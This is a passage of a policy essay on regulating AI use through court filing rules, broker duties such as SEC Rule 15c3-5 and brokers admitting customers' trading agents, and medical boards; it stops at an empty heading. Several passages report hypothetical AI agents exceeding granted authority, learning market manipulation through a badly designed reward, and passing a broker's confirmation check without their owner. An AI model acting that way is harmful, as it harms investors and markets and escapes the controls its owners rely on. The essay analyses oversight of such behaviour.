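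Some judges have changed their minds too. Judge Fuentes withdrew an AI order after finding it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. Where a court has AI-specific rules as well as general ones, the same conduct tends to break both. In *Mattox v. Product Innovations Research* (2025), the Eastern District of Oklahoma found that lawyers' use of AI had violated both Rule 11 and the court's own guidelines on AI disclosure and certification.

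In *Rule 11 Is enough*, Baskerville, a Colorado trial lawyer, makes the fullest argument for relying on existing duties alone. He compares an AI draft to a junior colleague's. The lawyer who edits and signs it answers for all of it, and no court asks which sentences the junior wrote. He points out that a Colorado disciplinary judge suspended a lawyer in 2023 over fictitious citations from ChatGPT, without any AI-labelling rule. He wants courts to follow Colorado's amended rules of professional conduct, in force since January 2026, under which lawyers' responsibilities stay the same whatever technology they use.

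Baskerville is persuasive about lawyers, but he relies heavily on professional discipline, which Moore and the *Hanson* plaintiffs would never face. Many people filing their first complaint also don't know what a signature certifies, as a lawyer would, and they are unlikely to learn it from a phrase like "warranted by existing law". They can follow a rule that tells them to look up every case before they file. The Tenth Circuit's clerk, Christopher Wolpert, made a related point when the court proposed its own rule. According to InternetUA, he told Reuters that lawyers already had to check their papers but that the court kept receiving AI-assisted ones that nobody had properly checked.

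Most civil courts already have the power they need, so the better argument for a new rule is that it gives people notice. A later section takes up the empirical question of whether notice changes what people file.

### Rules that require verification

The Tenth Circuit adopted a rule in November 2026 that requires lawyers and self-represented parties, from the start of 2027, to certify "human verification of all cited authorities and quotations" (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). It was the first such rule in any of the 13 federal appeals courts. The version proposed in September would also have required filers to confirm that a person had checked the legal analysis in any document prepared with AI.

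Connecticut's trial-court rule goes further than New York's Part 161 by covering evidence. Under section 4-9 of the state's Practice Book, as quoted by Law360, anyone who uses generative AI to create or edit a filed document "shall independently verify all citations, legal authorities or evidence produced by generative AI". Because the rule covers editing, it applies to a litigant who writes a brief alone and asks a chatbot to tidy it, though only what the chatbot produced needs checking. The judges also provided that neither the court nor its clerk has to review documents for compliance, which leaves that work to the filer and, in practice, the opponent. Connecticut's Appellate and Supreme Courts have also adopted AI rules, according to Law360's *New Conn. High Court Rules Put Filers On Hook For AI Errors*.

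Oklahoma's rules began with criminal appeals, which New York's rule on frivolous papers does not cover. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Order Adopting New Procedural Rule* calls for AI-generated content to be "verified as accurate by a person responsible for the document". The trial courts of Oklahoma County and Canadian County have since adopted similar wording for lawyers and self-represented litigants, according to a local report, Focal News' *Oklahoma and Canadian County Courts Impose New AI Verification Rules*.

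Pennsylvania may follow. In October 2026 a committee that advises the state's Supreme Court proposed that all filers "thoroughly review" AI-generated content and certify that they have done so. According to Altoona Mirror's *State may require court filers to verify AI citations* (2026), the review would cover summaries of legal principles as well as citations and quotations. That is sensible, because AI models can make other mistakes besides inventing cases. A District of Colorado order about one lawyer's brief lists misquoted cases, legal principles that do not appear in the decisions cited for them, and cases attributed to the wrong court. A filer who confirmed only that each case existed would miss all of these errors. Public comments on the Pennsylvania proposal closed on 24 November, and the committee can now revise it or send it to the justices for a vote.

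The Florida Supreme Court's 2026 rules require lawyers and self-represented litigants, when they sign a filing, to certify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate (LaGrone, 2026, *Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse*). The certification covers authorities from any source, AI or not, according to the State Bar of Wisconsin's *Florida Adopts AI Pleading Rule*.

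Florida and Connecticut build the certification into the signature. Every filer signs, so the judge and the opponent can't tell from the certification whether a filer used AI. They can tell if only AI users have to attach a separate certificate. Pennsylvania's drafters will need to decide which approach they want, since a certificate limited to AI users would make a verification rule a disclosure rule as well.

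Court rules on AI use have tended to cover more people over time. The Eastern District of Texas, a federal trial court, first applied its verification rule only to self-represented litigants. Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* (2025) describes a planned amendment that would extend the rule to everyone. The original limit was hard to defend because so many of the sanctions cases involve lawyers.

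### Rules that require disclosure

The Northern District of Texas, the federal trial court that covers Dallas, focuses more on disclosing AI use than on checking the output. Under its Local Rule 7.2(f), anyone who files a brief prepared with generative AI must say so on the first page, as the law firm FordHarrison's *Hey Claude, Write Me a Lawsuit* notes. A filer who omits this disclosure certifies that no part of the brief came from generative AI. The rule covers briefs, so by its wording a complaint drafted with a chatbot needs no disclosure.

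Many disclosure rules also require verification. In Kansas, Shawnee County District Court's *DCR 3.125 Pleadings Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* requires lawyers and self-represented litigants to check AI-drafted language using print reporters, legal databases "or other reliable means", and to disclose it "clearly marked on the first page". According to a survey by Yeary (2026), Judge Olvera of the Southern District of Texas wants parties to certify at the start of each case that they will either draft nothing with generative AI or have a person check what it drafts. The judge accepts print reporters and traditional databases for the check, and a litigant without a subscription may have to use them at a law library.

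In Colorado, Judge Nina Wang requires a statement about AI even from people who did not use it. *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings* (Wang, 2025) requires every filing in Wang's cases to carry a certificate about "the use, or non-use, of generative AI", signed by everyone who helped to draft the filing. If they used AI, they must also certify that a person reviewed the language it drafted, even if someone later edited that language, and that the citations are real. One sample certificate names ChatGPT and states that the client agreed to its use.

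Other Colorado judges have asked for more detail than Wang does. Baskerville quotes a state-court order that calls for AI-generated passages to be identified by page and paragraph or line. He says he could not comply honestly, because he cuts, rewrites and reorganises an AI draft until he no longer knows which words came from the AI. He also worries that marking the passages could reveal privileged material, such as research that a client prepared with AI and sent to him. This worry is reasonable, because courts disagree about how far such material is protected, but it applies much less to a one-line statement that AI was used somewhere in the document.

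*Rule 10 Artificial Intelligence* of the Santa Clara County Superior Court, in California, requires people who prepare a submission with generative AI to check it "for accuracy and completeness". They need to disclose AI use only in *ex parte* material, which the other side can't check because the judge considers it without hearing from them. Such material includes search warrant affidavits, wiretap applications and requests for emergency restraining orders. The rule therefore covers a police officer who drafts a warrant application with AI, as well as a person seeking protection from a violent partner.

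Disclosure is probably most useful in applications for search warrants. The suspect isn't there to object when a judge signs a warrant, and knowing that software wrote part of the affidavit gives the judge a reason to question the officer before anyone searches a home. Disclosure matters less in an ordinary lawsuit, where the opponent has every reason to look for invented cases and the judge can sanction whoever cited them without knowing where they came from.

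#### The free-speech challenge in Colorado

Disclosure rules make people say something they might prefer not to say, which opens the rules to First Amendment challenges in the United States. The plaintiff in *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition* brought such a challenge, asking Judge Wang to vacate a reference to her standing order. He argued that it compelled speech, violated due process and equal protection, intruded on protected work product and amounted to legislating from the bench. In April 2026 she denied the request and rejected all of his arguments in one sentence: "These arguments are without merit." The passage appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026).

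The ruling is a weak precedent because Wang was judging her own order, gave no reasons on the point, and cannot bind judges elsewhere. The reasoning comes from the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog written mostly by law professors. It compares the AI certificate to statements courts already require in briefs, such as word counts and disclosures of who paid for an outside group's brief. Those requirements generally do not receive First Amendment scrutiny. The comparison seems right, and a higher court would probably agree with the result. The plaintiff's complaint about work product is harder to dismiss in a sentence, at least for orders like the one Baskerville describes.

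### Bans, mostly narrow ones

Few courts forbid filers to use AI. In the best-known example, the judges of the federal Western District of North Carolina ordered lawyers to certify with every brief that they had not used AI to prepare it, according to Law360's tracker. Even that order exempted AI built into the standard legal research databases. Without that exemption, few lawyers could have signed truthfully. As those databases add more generative features, the exemption covers more of the AI use the judges wanted to prevent.

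Other bans apply to one setting or one person. Thornton Municipal Court's *Artificial Intelligence Assistance in Pleadings, Motions, and While in Court Proceedings* (2026) prohibits parties in the Colorado city court from using AI live in the courtroom if their reliance on it causes delays. FordHarrison relays a report from practitioners that the Texas Workforce Commission, a state agency, no longer lets people without lawyers use AI during mediation, after chatbots convinced some that their claims were worth millions. If the report is accurate, the ban applies only to people who have no lawyer to advise them.

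Judges have also banned AI as a punishment. In one case that Ropes & Gray describe, a court ordered the plaintiffs' lawyers to redraft their pleadings entirely without generative AI. In May 2026, a Florida appeals court went further and barred a self-represented man who had filed false citations from filing anything more there unless a Florida lawyer signs it (Perez, 2026, *Florida Panel Says ADA Doesn't Entitle Pro Se Filer To Use AI*). For him, a rule on outsiders' use of AI has become a limit on access, and he cannot be heard in that court if no lawyer will take his case.

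The main rules differ as much in their penalties as in their duties.

| Rule | Whom and what it covers | Duty | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth Circuit, from January 2027 | Lawyers and self-represented parties on appeal | Certify human verification | Court treats the issue as waived, strikes the paper, or affirms or dismisses the appeal; fines or fees |
| Connecticut, section 4-9 | Anyone who files a document made or edited with AI | Verify citations, authorities and evidence | Sanctions up to losing the case by nonsuit or default |
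| Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals | Documents in criminal appeals | Verify AI content | Waiver of the issue, striking, contempt |
| Pennsylvania proposal | All filers who use AI | Review and certify | Reprimand, fine or dismissal |
| Northern District of Texas, Rule 7.2(f) | Anyone who files a brief made with AI | Disclose on the first page | None of its own |
| Judge Wang, Colorado | Everyone who helps to draft any filing in Wang's cases | Certify use or non-use, and verify | Court may strike the paper, with leave to refile |
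| Santa Clara, Rule 10 | Everyone who submits material to the court | Verify; disclose in *ex parte* material | None of its own |

Waiver deserves more caution than it has received. If an appeals court treats an argument as waived because a lawyer did not check a citation, the client loses that argument, which in a criminal appeal could be the best ground for overturning the conviction. The client may never have seen the brief. Rule 11, by contrast, protects a represented party from paying for a lawyer's bad legal arguments.

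Judges also disagree about how to respond when a self-represented litigant omits a required certificate. Mealey's *Pro Se Plaintiffs’ Failure To Comply With AI Certifications Nets Different Results* (2025) compares two federal courts, in Georgia and North Carolina. One struck the plaintiff's motion for summary judgment, while the other considered the certificate a protection for the court and refused to let the opponent use the requirement against the plaintiff.

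A local rule can also fail for procedural reasons. Westmoreland County, Pennsylvania, posted an order in March 2026 that requires an affidavit about AI use in filings. Evans Legal's *Westmoreland Co. Order for Generative AI* found no record that the county had published the order in the state's official bulletin, and publication there seems to be necessary for it to take effect.

### Canada's paired documents and England's reliance on lawyers' duties

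On 20 December 2023, Canada's Federal Court, which hears immigration, intellectual property and other federal cases, issued a notice to parties and lawyers about their use of AI and interim principles for its own use. Under the notice, updated in May 2024, anyone who submits a document prepared for litigation with AI-generated content, including a self-represented litigant, must declare this in the first paragraph. A declaration isn't required if AI only suggested changes that a person then made. The court also undertook not to hold the declaration itself against anyone, which partly addresses Baskerville's concern about stigma.

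In the companion principles, the court promised not to use AI to make its judgments and orders without first consulting the public, and committed its members and law clerks to checking any AI output they use. Issuing the two documents together makes it easier to ask litigants to be candid, because the court has accepted limits on itself. But enforcement remains one-sided. In *Lloyd's Register Canada v. Choi* (2025), the court removed a self-represented litigant's motion record from the file after he failed to declare his use of AI and cited cases that did not exist. The principles give him no equivalent remedy if a clerk ignores them.

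England has so far relied mainly on existing duties. In *Ayinde v. Haringey*, decided in June 2025, the High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check it against authoritative sources, and listed its existing powers, from a public reprimand to contempt proceedings. In early 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, consulted on whether lawyers need further rules for preparing court documents with AI. It provisionally concluded that most documents need no AI declaration if a named lawyer takes responsibility for them. For trial witness statements, however, it proposed that lawyers declare they had not used AI to generate or reword the evidence. This distinction is sound because nobody can check whether a witness would have chosen certain words the way they can check a citation in a legal database.

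The consultation covered lawyers but not litigants in person, the English term for people who represent themselves. Official guidance suggests that a judge who suspects a litigant in person has used a chatbot should ask what checks they made and tell them that they are responsible for what they put before the court. The English courts therefore rely partly on guidance for their own judges to address AI use by litigants in person.

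### Who stays unbound

Even if every court adopted the widest of these rules, the company that provides the chatbot would owe the court nothing under them. A litigant can lose an appeal over eleven invented cases, while the provider of the tool that probably invented them does not have to change it or even hear about the problem. Courts have a separate power to order a company, like any other witness, to hand over evidence, but judges may hesitate to use it. In *Assini v. Hayward*, the New York case that gave a self-represented litigant's prompts some protection, the judge refused to enforce a subpoena to OpenAI for them, according to Mondaq's *Subpoena for AI Prompts of Pro Se Civil Litigant Denied*.

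People who draft a paper without signing it are also hard to reach. To include them, Wang's order requires everyone who contributed to sign. But if a friend or an unlicensed document service writes a tenant's brief and stays hidden, the judge can't readily do more under that order than strike the brief, which hurts the tenant. Sometimes the hidden contributor is the client. In a case that the English High Court decided together with *Ayinde*, a solicitor filed material in which 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The client had done the research with AI, and the solicitor had relied on it without checking. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator.

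Finally, these rules do not apply to people who never file anything. A landlord can use a chatbot to draft a letter threatening a tenant with eviction under a statute that does not exist. If the tenant believes it and moves out, no one has signed a court paper and no judge is likely to see the letter.

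## The case for making licensed firms answer for AI use in securities markets

Americans need a broker to trade on a stock exchange, because the Securities Exchange Act lets only registered broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves) become members of an exchange. An ordinary investor's order must therefore pass through a firm that can lose its licence, whether a person or a chatbot decided to place the order. Courts lack this control over people who represent themselves, because their filings don't have to pass through a lawyer.

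One reason to make licensed firms answer for AI use is that there are far fewer of them than there are investors. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has a little over 3,000 member firms, and tens of millions of people invest through them. A regulator that binds the firms doesn't have to find the investors, learn which of them use AI or inspect the software on their computers. The firms already know who their customers are, hold their money and can refuse an order before it reaches the market.

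Most of these firms can also pay for their mistakes. *How good was 2025 for brokerages?* (Salinger, 2026) puts the pretax profits of FINRA-registered firms at $115 billion in 2025, though that total includes many small firms with little to spare. Regulators also inspect these firms. Examiners can ask a broker for its procedures and logs before anything has gone wrong, whereas a court usually learns about a litigant's chatbot only after a false citation turns up. *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) reports that SEC examiners planned to look at conflicts over fees, complex products and threats from "super intelligence", the agency's current term for AI.

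### Rules for SEC staff, for firms and for everyone

Some US securities rules that bear on AI govern the SEC's own staff, others govern registered firms, and the prohibitions on fraud and manipulation apply to everyone.

The rules for SEC staff are the newest. On 1 August 2025, the SEC (2025) announced an AI task force under its chief AI officer, Valerie Szczepanik. The task force centralises the agency's AI work, removes barriers to it and maintains governance, according to an SEC web page (2024) last reviewed in October 2026. *SEC Chairman Atkins on AI*, the law firm Goodwin's summary of a March 2026 speech, lists risk assessments for examinations among the purposes of the agency's AI tools. The SEC may therefore use AI to help decide which brokers to inspect.

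*OMB Memorandum M-25-21 Compliance Plan* (Szczepanik, 2025) sets out how the SEC meant to follow the White House memorandum on federal AI use, and does not bind brokers or investors. Staff reach language models through secure internal systems, and the agency vets each tool. Every division will have to certify once a year that its list of AI uses is complete. Much of the rest had not yet been put in place in September 2025. The agency-wide framework for managing AI risks was in draft, and the SEC had yet to develop a process for documenting the memorandum's minimum safeguards.

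Firms' central duty comes from FINRA Rule 3110, which requires each member to have a supervisory system that suits its business and is reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's rules. The firm must write down its procedures and put qualified people in charge of applying them. In Regulatory Notice 24-09, issued in June 2024, FINRA added no new duties but reminded members that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, whether a firm builds the tool or buys it.

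Rule 3110 requires a firm to supervise its business and the people who work in it. A customer is not the firm's employee or agent, so the rule doesn't require the firm to supervise how the customer makes decisions, with or without AI. It does cover how the firm handles the customer's order.

The prohibitions on fraud and manipulation, chiefly sections 9 and 10(b) of the Exchange Act and the SEC's Rule 10b-5, bind an individual using a chatbot as much as a bank, and they cover AI use without mentioning it. The SEC has already brought several cases over "AI washing", in which businesses overstated their use of AI to investors, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* recounts. But the SEC usually applies these provisions after the harm, against one person at a time, and often has to prove what that person intended, whereas a duty on brokers can stop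 an order before it does harm.

### What FINRA has observed about firms' agents

In its 2026 oversight report, published on 9 December 2025, FINRA (2025) discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time, as the law firm Debevoise notes in *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). An agent might act beyond the authority its user meant to give it, or disclose sensitive data. It might take so many steps that nobody can reconstruct why it acted. A badly designed reward could also lead it to choose actions that harm investors or markets. FINRA suggested that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems, where to keep a person involved, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions.

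The report offers all of this as advice and disclaims any new legal requirement. The advice matters in practice because Rule 3110 already requires firms to have a reasonably designed supervisory system. If a firm gives an AI agent access to customer accounts and keeps no record of what the agent does there, an examiner can ask how the firm's supervision meets that standard.

In January 2026, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer described what its staff had learned from talking to numerous member firms. Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, lists six types of agent that the industry was beginning to explore:

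- conversational agents that answer questions and carry out tasks across several systems
- software development agents
- agents that detect and prevent fraud
- surveillance agents that look for market manipulation and money laundering
- agents that run and adapt business processes
- trade execution agents, which analyse the market, generate strategies and place trades

Ruppert gives no figures for how many firms use each type, so the list shows which types exist but gives little indication of how common they are. When FINRA surveyed firms about generative AI in general, the top use was much more routine: summarising documents and extracting information from them.

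FINRA published its next annual report on 7 December 2026. By then, a quarter of member firms had reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) describes FINRA's suggestions, which had become more specific, including narrow access for agents, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts.

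These recommendations mostly concern AI that a firm runs itself. Firms deal with customers' AI under a separate duty to watch customers' orders for signs of manipulation. FINRA's 2026 report describes firms that follow a customer's activity across several platforms and monitor related accounts for wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves to make a security look active. A firm can do this without knowing whether a person or a program placed the orders.

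### How Rule 15c3-5 reaches a customer's software

SEC Rule 15c3-5, often called the market access rule, is the clearest model for regulating customers through a gatekeeper. By 2010 some brokers were letting hedge funds and other customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier, and a few applied no checks beforehand. In its adopting release, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC calculated that a faulty algorithm sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would enter 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes.

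The rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), works in six steps.

1. It binds any broker-dealer that can trade on an exchange as a member, or on an alternative trading system (a private trading venue) as a subscriber. The firm is responsible for orders that customers send under its identifier as well as for its own.
2. The firm sets a credit limit for each customer in advance. Its systems must reject an order that would take the customer over the limit.
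3. The systems must also reject apparent mistakes, such as an order of an abnormal size or price, or one that seems to duplicate another.
4. Before an order goes out, the firm checks it against the rules that only make sense at that stage, such as a halt in trading or a ban on that customer trading that security. Only people and accounts that the firm has authorised may use the system.
5. The firm's surveillance staff receive a report of each trade immediately. They can look for manipulation later.
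6. The firm keeps these controls under its own "direct and exclusive control". It may let a customer run some of the regulatory checks only if that customer is a registered broker-dealer too, and even then the firm remains responsible. It reviews the controls every year, and its chief executive certifies them.

The SEC considered putting the duty elsewhere. Some commenters wanted the exchanges to run the checks, since exchanges could treat all orders alike. Another wanted the rule to apply directly to non-broker subscribers to private trading venues. The SEC decided that brokers should carry the main responsibility. It also decided that when a non-broker subscriber deals directly with a venue, the broker-dealer operating the venue was best placed to apply the controls. This closed the only route by which an order could have reached these markets without going through a regulated firm.

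Rule 15c3-5 applies regardless of who or what produced an order, so it covered AI agents from the day they began to trade, without amendment. Unlike a disclosure rule for court filings, it does not depend on a definition of generative AI or on people honestly reporting whether they used it.

#### A run of oversized orders

Suppose a small trading company that is not a broker sends its orders to an exchange through a broker. The broker has given it a credit limit of $1 million and rejects any single order above $600,000. The company's software is supposed to buy 200 shares of a $50 stock, which would cost $10,000. Because of a bug, it orders 10,000 shares, worth $500,000, and repeats the order ten times a second.

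The first two orders get through, because each is below $600,000 and together they total exactly $1 million. The third, a fifth of a second after the first, would bring the total to $1.5 million, so the broker's system rejects it and all later orders. In two minutes the software would send 1,200 orders worth $600 million, but only $1 million worth would reach the exchange.

This works because the broker counts orders when the customer enters them. If it counted only completed trades, the software could place many more orders while the first ones waited for a seller. The SEC allows a broker to discount orders that are unlikely to go through, if it has a reasonable model for estimating how likely they are. With a discount of 50%, four orders would reach the exchange before the system rejected the fifth, and the company could end up with $2 million of stock.

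Tighter settings would have stopped the first order. One option was a $100,000 limit on order size, which would still have allowed orders ten times the normal size. Another was a method the SEC described, in which a broker divides a $1 million limit among five trading venues and allows $200,000 at each. That method is crude, because the customer can't use an unused allowance at one venue to trade more at another.

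Brokers do not always choose sensible settings. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page on what its examiners have found, describes firms that set limits at unreasonable levels and firms that relied on several separate control systems without looking at the total. The most expensive example came in August 2012, when Knight Capital, a large trading firm, lost over $460 million. Its own system sent more than four million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The market access rule had been in force for more than a year, but Knight's controls could not stop the orders. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in the first case under the rule.

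Even with good settings, there are several things a broker can't see. If the trading company has accounts at three brokers, each with a limit of $1 million, its software can enter $3 million of orders and no broker will see more than a third of them. A broker also can't see the reasons for an order. If the software has made up a favourable earnings announcement, it might buy the stock in a hundred orders of $10,000, none of which looks like a mistake. The credit limit protects the broker and the market from a customer who can't pay, but it does little to protect a customer who can pay from losing the money.

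Manipulation is even harder to catch in advance. The software might enter twenty buy orders of $40,000 each, wait for the apparent demand to push up the price, sell shares the company already owns and then cancel the buy orders. The orders total $800,000, which is within the limit, and each is valid on its own. The pattern resembles spoofing, the illegal practice of misleading other traders with orders one plans to cancel, but it becomes visible only after the cancellations. The SEC expects brokers to look for such patterns "in a timely fashion", which can mean after the company has made its profit.

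### The SEC's withdrawn proposal on predictive data analytics

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a much more intrusive rule for firms' own technology. It would have covered any model, algorithm or similar process that a broker or investment adviser used to predict or guide investors' behaviour. The typical worry was an app that nudged customers to trade often because the firm earned more when they did. Firms would have had to find such conflicts of interest and eliminate or neutralise their effect, whereas existing rules often let a firm disclose a conflict and carry on.

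The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, together with 13 others. In its notice, it gave no reason specific to this proposal, saying only that it did not intend to issue final rules on any of the 14 and would publish a new proposal if it decided to act again. Criticism over the previous two years probably contributed to the withdrawal. Brokers and advisers objected that the definition was wide enough to cover a spreadsheet, and argued that disclosure should remain an acceptable remedy for most conflicts. Two of the five commissioners had opposed the proposal from the start. Paul Atkins then became chairman in April 2025, after a change of administration.

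The proposal dealt with AI that firms use on investors, so its withdrawal did not affect investors' own use of AI. But the withdrawal points to a political weakness in relying on gatekeepers. A few thousand profitable firms are easy to regulate because they are organised and can afford compliance departments. For the same reasons, they can oppose a rule they dislike more effectively than self-represented litigants, who have no trade association.

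### Brokers that let customers' agents trade

Some brokers now invite customers to connect their own AI agents. Inskip (2026) tested 14 brokers for *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading* by opening accounts with real money, and found that seven ran an official connection for AI agents in November 2026, all launched that year. The connections use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets an AI application use another company's data and functions. Anthropic originally developed the protocol, according to Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools*.

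| Broker | Who releases an order | Main limits on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers | The customer by default; the agent, for customers who qualify | Agents that trade alone can use only cash set aside for them, with no margin or short selling |
| Webull | The customer, through Webull's hosted server; the agent, through tools on the customer's own computer | Caps on order value and number of shares, a list of permitted securities, read-only mode |
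| Robinhood | The agent, unless the customer turns on approvals | A separate account for the agent's trades; no cap on orders |
| Public | The agent, once the customer has approved a strategy | Optional separate account; no cap that the customer can set |
| tastytrade | The agent, after a dry run of the same order | Default cap of $50,000 on an order's effect on buying power; read-only mode |
| Moomoo | The agent or the customer, as the customer chooses | No separate account |
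| TradeStation | The customer | The account's existing permissions and risk controls |

When Interactive Brokers opened accounts to Anthropic's Claude in June 2026, a person had to approve every order (Chmiel, 2026, *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude, Letting AI Draft Trades*). In October it announced an option for the agent to trade alone. A customer qualifies by approving at least ten trades of $100 or more that the AI has drafted over two weeks. Webull tightened its rules in September, when it began to require customers to confirm each order that an agent prepares through its hosted server.

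A confirmation step does not always involve a person. At tastytrade, an agent must first simulate the order and obtain a code that lasts 60 seconds and works only for that exact order. But the same agent obtains the code and uses it, so it can pass the check while its owner is asleep. The broker admits this in its documentation. The broker also tags each order that an agent submits through the connection, which would help an investigator later.

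Robinhood's AI trading product, launched in May 2026, uses a separate account so that an agent can spend only what the customer has deposited there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). For someone who deposits $2,000, this is a better safeguard than anything in Rule 15c3-5. The agent can still read the customer's other Robinhood accounts. InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* reports that Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instructions with what the agent did, which may help settle disputes.

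The legal terms in Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* tell customers "You assume all risk for orders placed by your AI agent" and say that the company does not control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents. Terms like these may well decide whether Robinhood or the customer bears a loss. They can't release Robinhood from its duties to regulators, because the Exchange Act voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act or the rules under it. Robinhood must still supervise its own business and watch for manipulative trading, even if it declines to supervise the agents.

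The brokers' own limits matter more because Rule 15c3-5 may not apply to many small investors' orders at the broker they deal with. The rule covers access to exchanges and alternative trading systems, but retail brokers often send orders to a wholesale trading firm instead. No rule requires a separate account, a cap on orders or human approval for a customer's agent, so the terms vary widely. FINRA's latest advice is to keep agents out of trading systems altogether. If it took the same view of customers' agents, most of the products in the table would have to change.

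### Where no broker stands in the way

Some of the harm AI can do to investors starts outside any licensed firm. FINRA's 2026 report describes fraudsters who invite people into investment clubs on social media, tell them when to buy a small company's shares and at what price, and sell their own shares as the price rises. A chatbot could run many of these conversations at once. The victim's broker receives a buy order from a real customer for an amount the customer can afford. The broker might notice many customers buying the same obscure stock, but it has no control over the person or software that persuaded them.

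The same is true of an investor who asks a chatbot what to buy and then types in the order. Cryptocurrency can remove the broker, since an agent that controls a customer's private wallet can trade on a decentralised exchange without going through a firm. The prohibitions on fraud still apply if the asset is a security, but with no firm acting as gatekeeper, the SEC has to find and pursue the individual.

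### Manipulation that nobody intended

An agent could also manipulate a market without being told to. Suppose a customer tells an agent to make money on small stocks, and it learns by trial and error to place and cancel orders in the pattern described above. Rule 10b-5 requires scienter, which the Supreme Court defined in 1976 as an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Lower courts also accept some forms of recklessness. A customer who never looked at the orders may have had no such intent and may not have been reckless, at least until a broker warned them.

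Gatekeeper rules partly fill this gap, because a regulator can discipline a broker for poor surveillance without proving what any customer intended. FINRA's rule on disruptive trading also helps by describing typical order patterns that members may not engage in or facilitate. But the broker still has to tell manipulation from ordinary trading, and some legitimate strategies complete only a small share of their orders. When the broker is unsure, it can question the customer, restrict the account or close it. It can't fine the customer, who may connect the same agent to another broker the next day.

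### Firms that keep agents out

A broker that answers for what agents do can reduce its risk simply by refusing them. Four of the brokers that Inskip reviews (Ally Invest, Fidelity, Firstrade and Merrill Edge) have no public interface that an agent could connect to. Charles Schwab plans an official connection that would let an AI tool look up a client's balances and help with research, but not transfer funds. Inskip doesn't report the reasons, which may be commercial or technical. Even so, liability gives brokers a real incentive to refuse agents. None of the seven brokers that admit them charges for the connection, and most charge no commission on US shares, so one expensive failure could outweigh the income from a great many customers.

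Refusing AI agents affects small investors most, because large institutions have sent automated orders through brokers for decades. It may also make agents harder for brokers to detect. Independent developers have built connections to Schwab's official trading interface without Schwab's approval, and some of these connections let an agent place orders. An agent that can operate a web browser could log in with its owner's password. In either case, the broker gives up the approval steps and caps that its competitors offer but has the same duty to watch the resulting trades.

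For now, competition seems to influence brokers more than fear of liability does. All seven brokers changed their terms between late July and early November 2026. Some added controls, as Webull did, but TradeStation dropped its $10,000 minimum balance, and Interactive Brokers offered trading by agents without human approval less than five months after it had required a person to approve every order.

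## The case for regulating the AI tool when no licensed doctor is involved

In most of medicine, a doctor controls patients' access to treatment much as a broker controls investors' access to a stock exchange. A patient can't collect a prescription drug until someone with a licence has approved it, and that person can lose the licence for approving it carelessly. If an AI system questions the patient and approves the drug itself, a medical board may have nobody to discipline, because its power depends on licences. The duty to get the decision right then has to fall on the company that provides the system, or else on the patient.

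Patients are badly placed to carry the duty of checking an AI tool's output. Someone whose chatbot advises them to stay on a blood thinner can't check that advice with one search, the way a litigant can look up a case that a chatbot cites. A faulty system can also repeat the same mistake with every patient who takes the drug, and only the provider can fix the system.

### Whom a medical board can discipline

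State medical boards decide who may practise medicine, investigate complaints, and can reprimand doctors, put them on probation or take away their licences. In some states, including Utah, the board advises a government department that makes the final decision. Boards deal with one person at a time. On 21 May, the Utah board interviewed several clinicians on probation, approved supervisors for two of them and supported suspending another's licence (Utah Medical Board, 2026).

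A patient can ask a chatbot about chest pain without involving a doctor, and the company behind the chatbot has no medical licence for regulators to suspend. A state can still take legal action against the company for practising medicine without a licence, but legislators wrote most of those laws with people posing as doctors in mind.

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), whose members are the 69 boards, built its AI policy around this limit. *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (FSMB, 2024) states that boards "do not regulate tools or technologies" and leaves responsibility with the doctor who uses them. A doctor who follows an AI recommendation must be able to explain why it met the standard of care (what a competent doctor would have done). Following it without a reason may breach that standard even if the patient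 recovers. A doctor who rejects the recommendation should record why. Doctors should also check any medical records that AI drafts and tell patients when and how they use AI. The policy therefore gives doctors both a verification rule and a disclosure rule.

This works while a doctor is present, because the doctor can compare the output with the patient and refuse to act on it. When a system renews a prescription alone, there is no human reasoning for a board to examine. The Federation partly anticipated this in 2024, when it urged states to examine how their laws define the practice of medicine so that they could keep overseeing whoever provides care, "human or otherwise". But it did not write rules for that situation. In June 2026, its staff told Utah's board that their guidance treats AI as a tool that assists a provider and does not cover autonomous use, according to the meeting's minutes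 (Utah Medical Board, 2026).

### Boards' own use of AI

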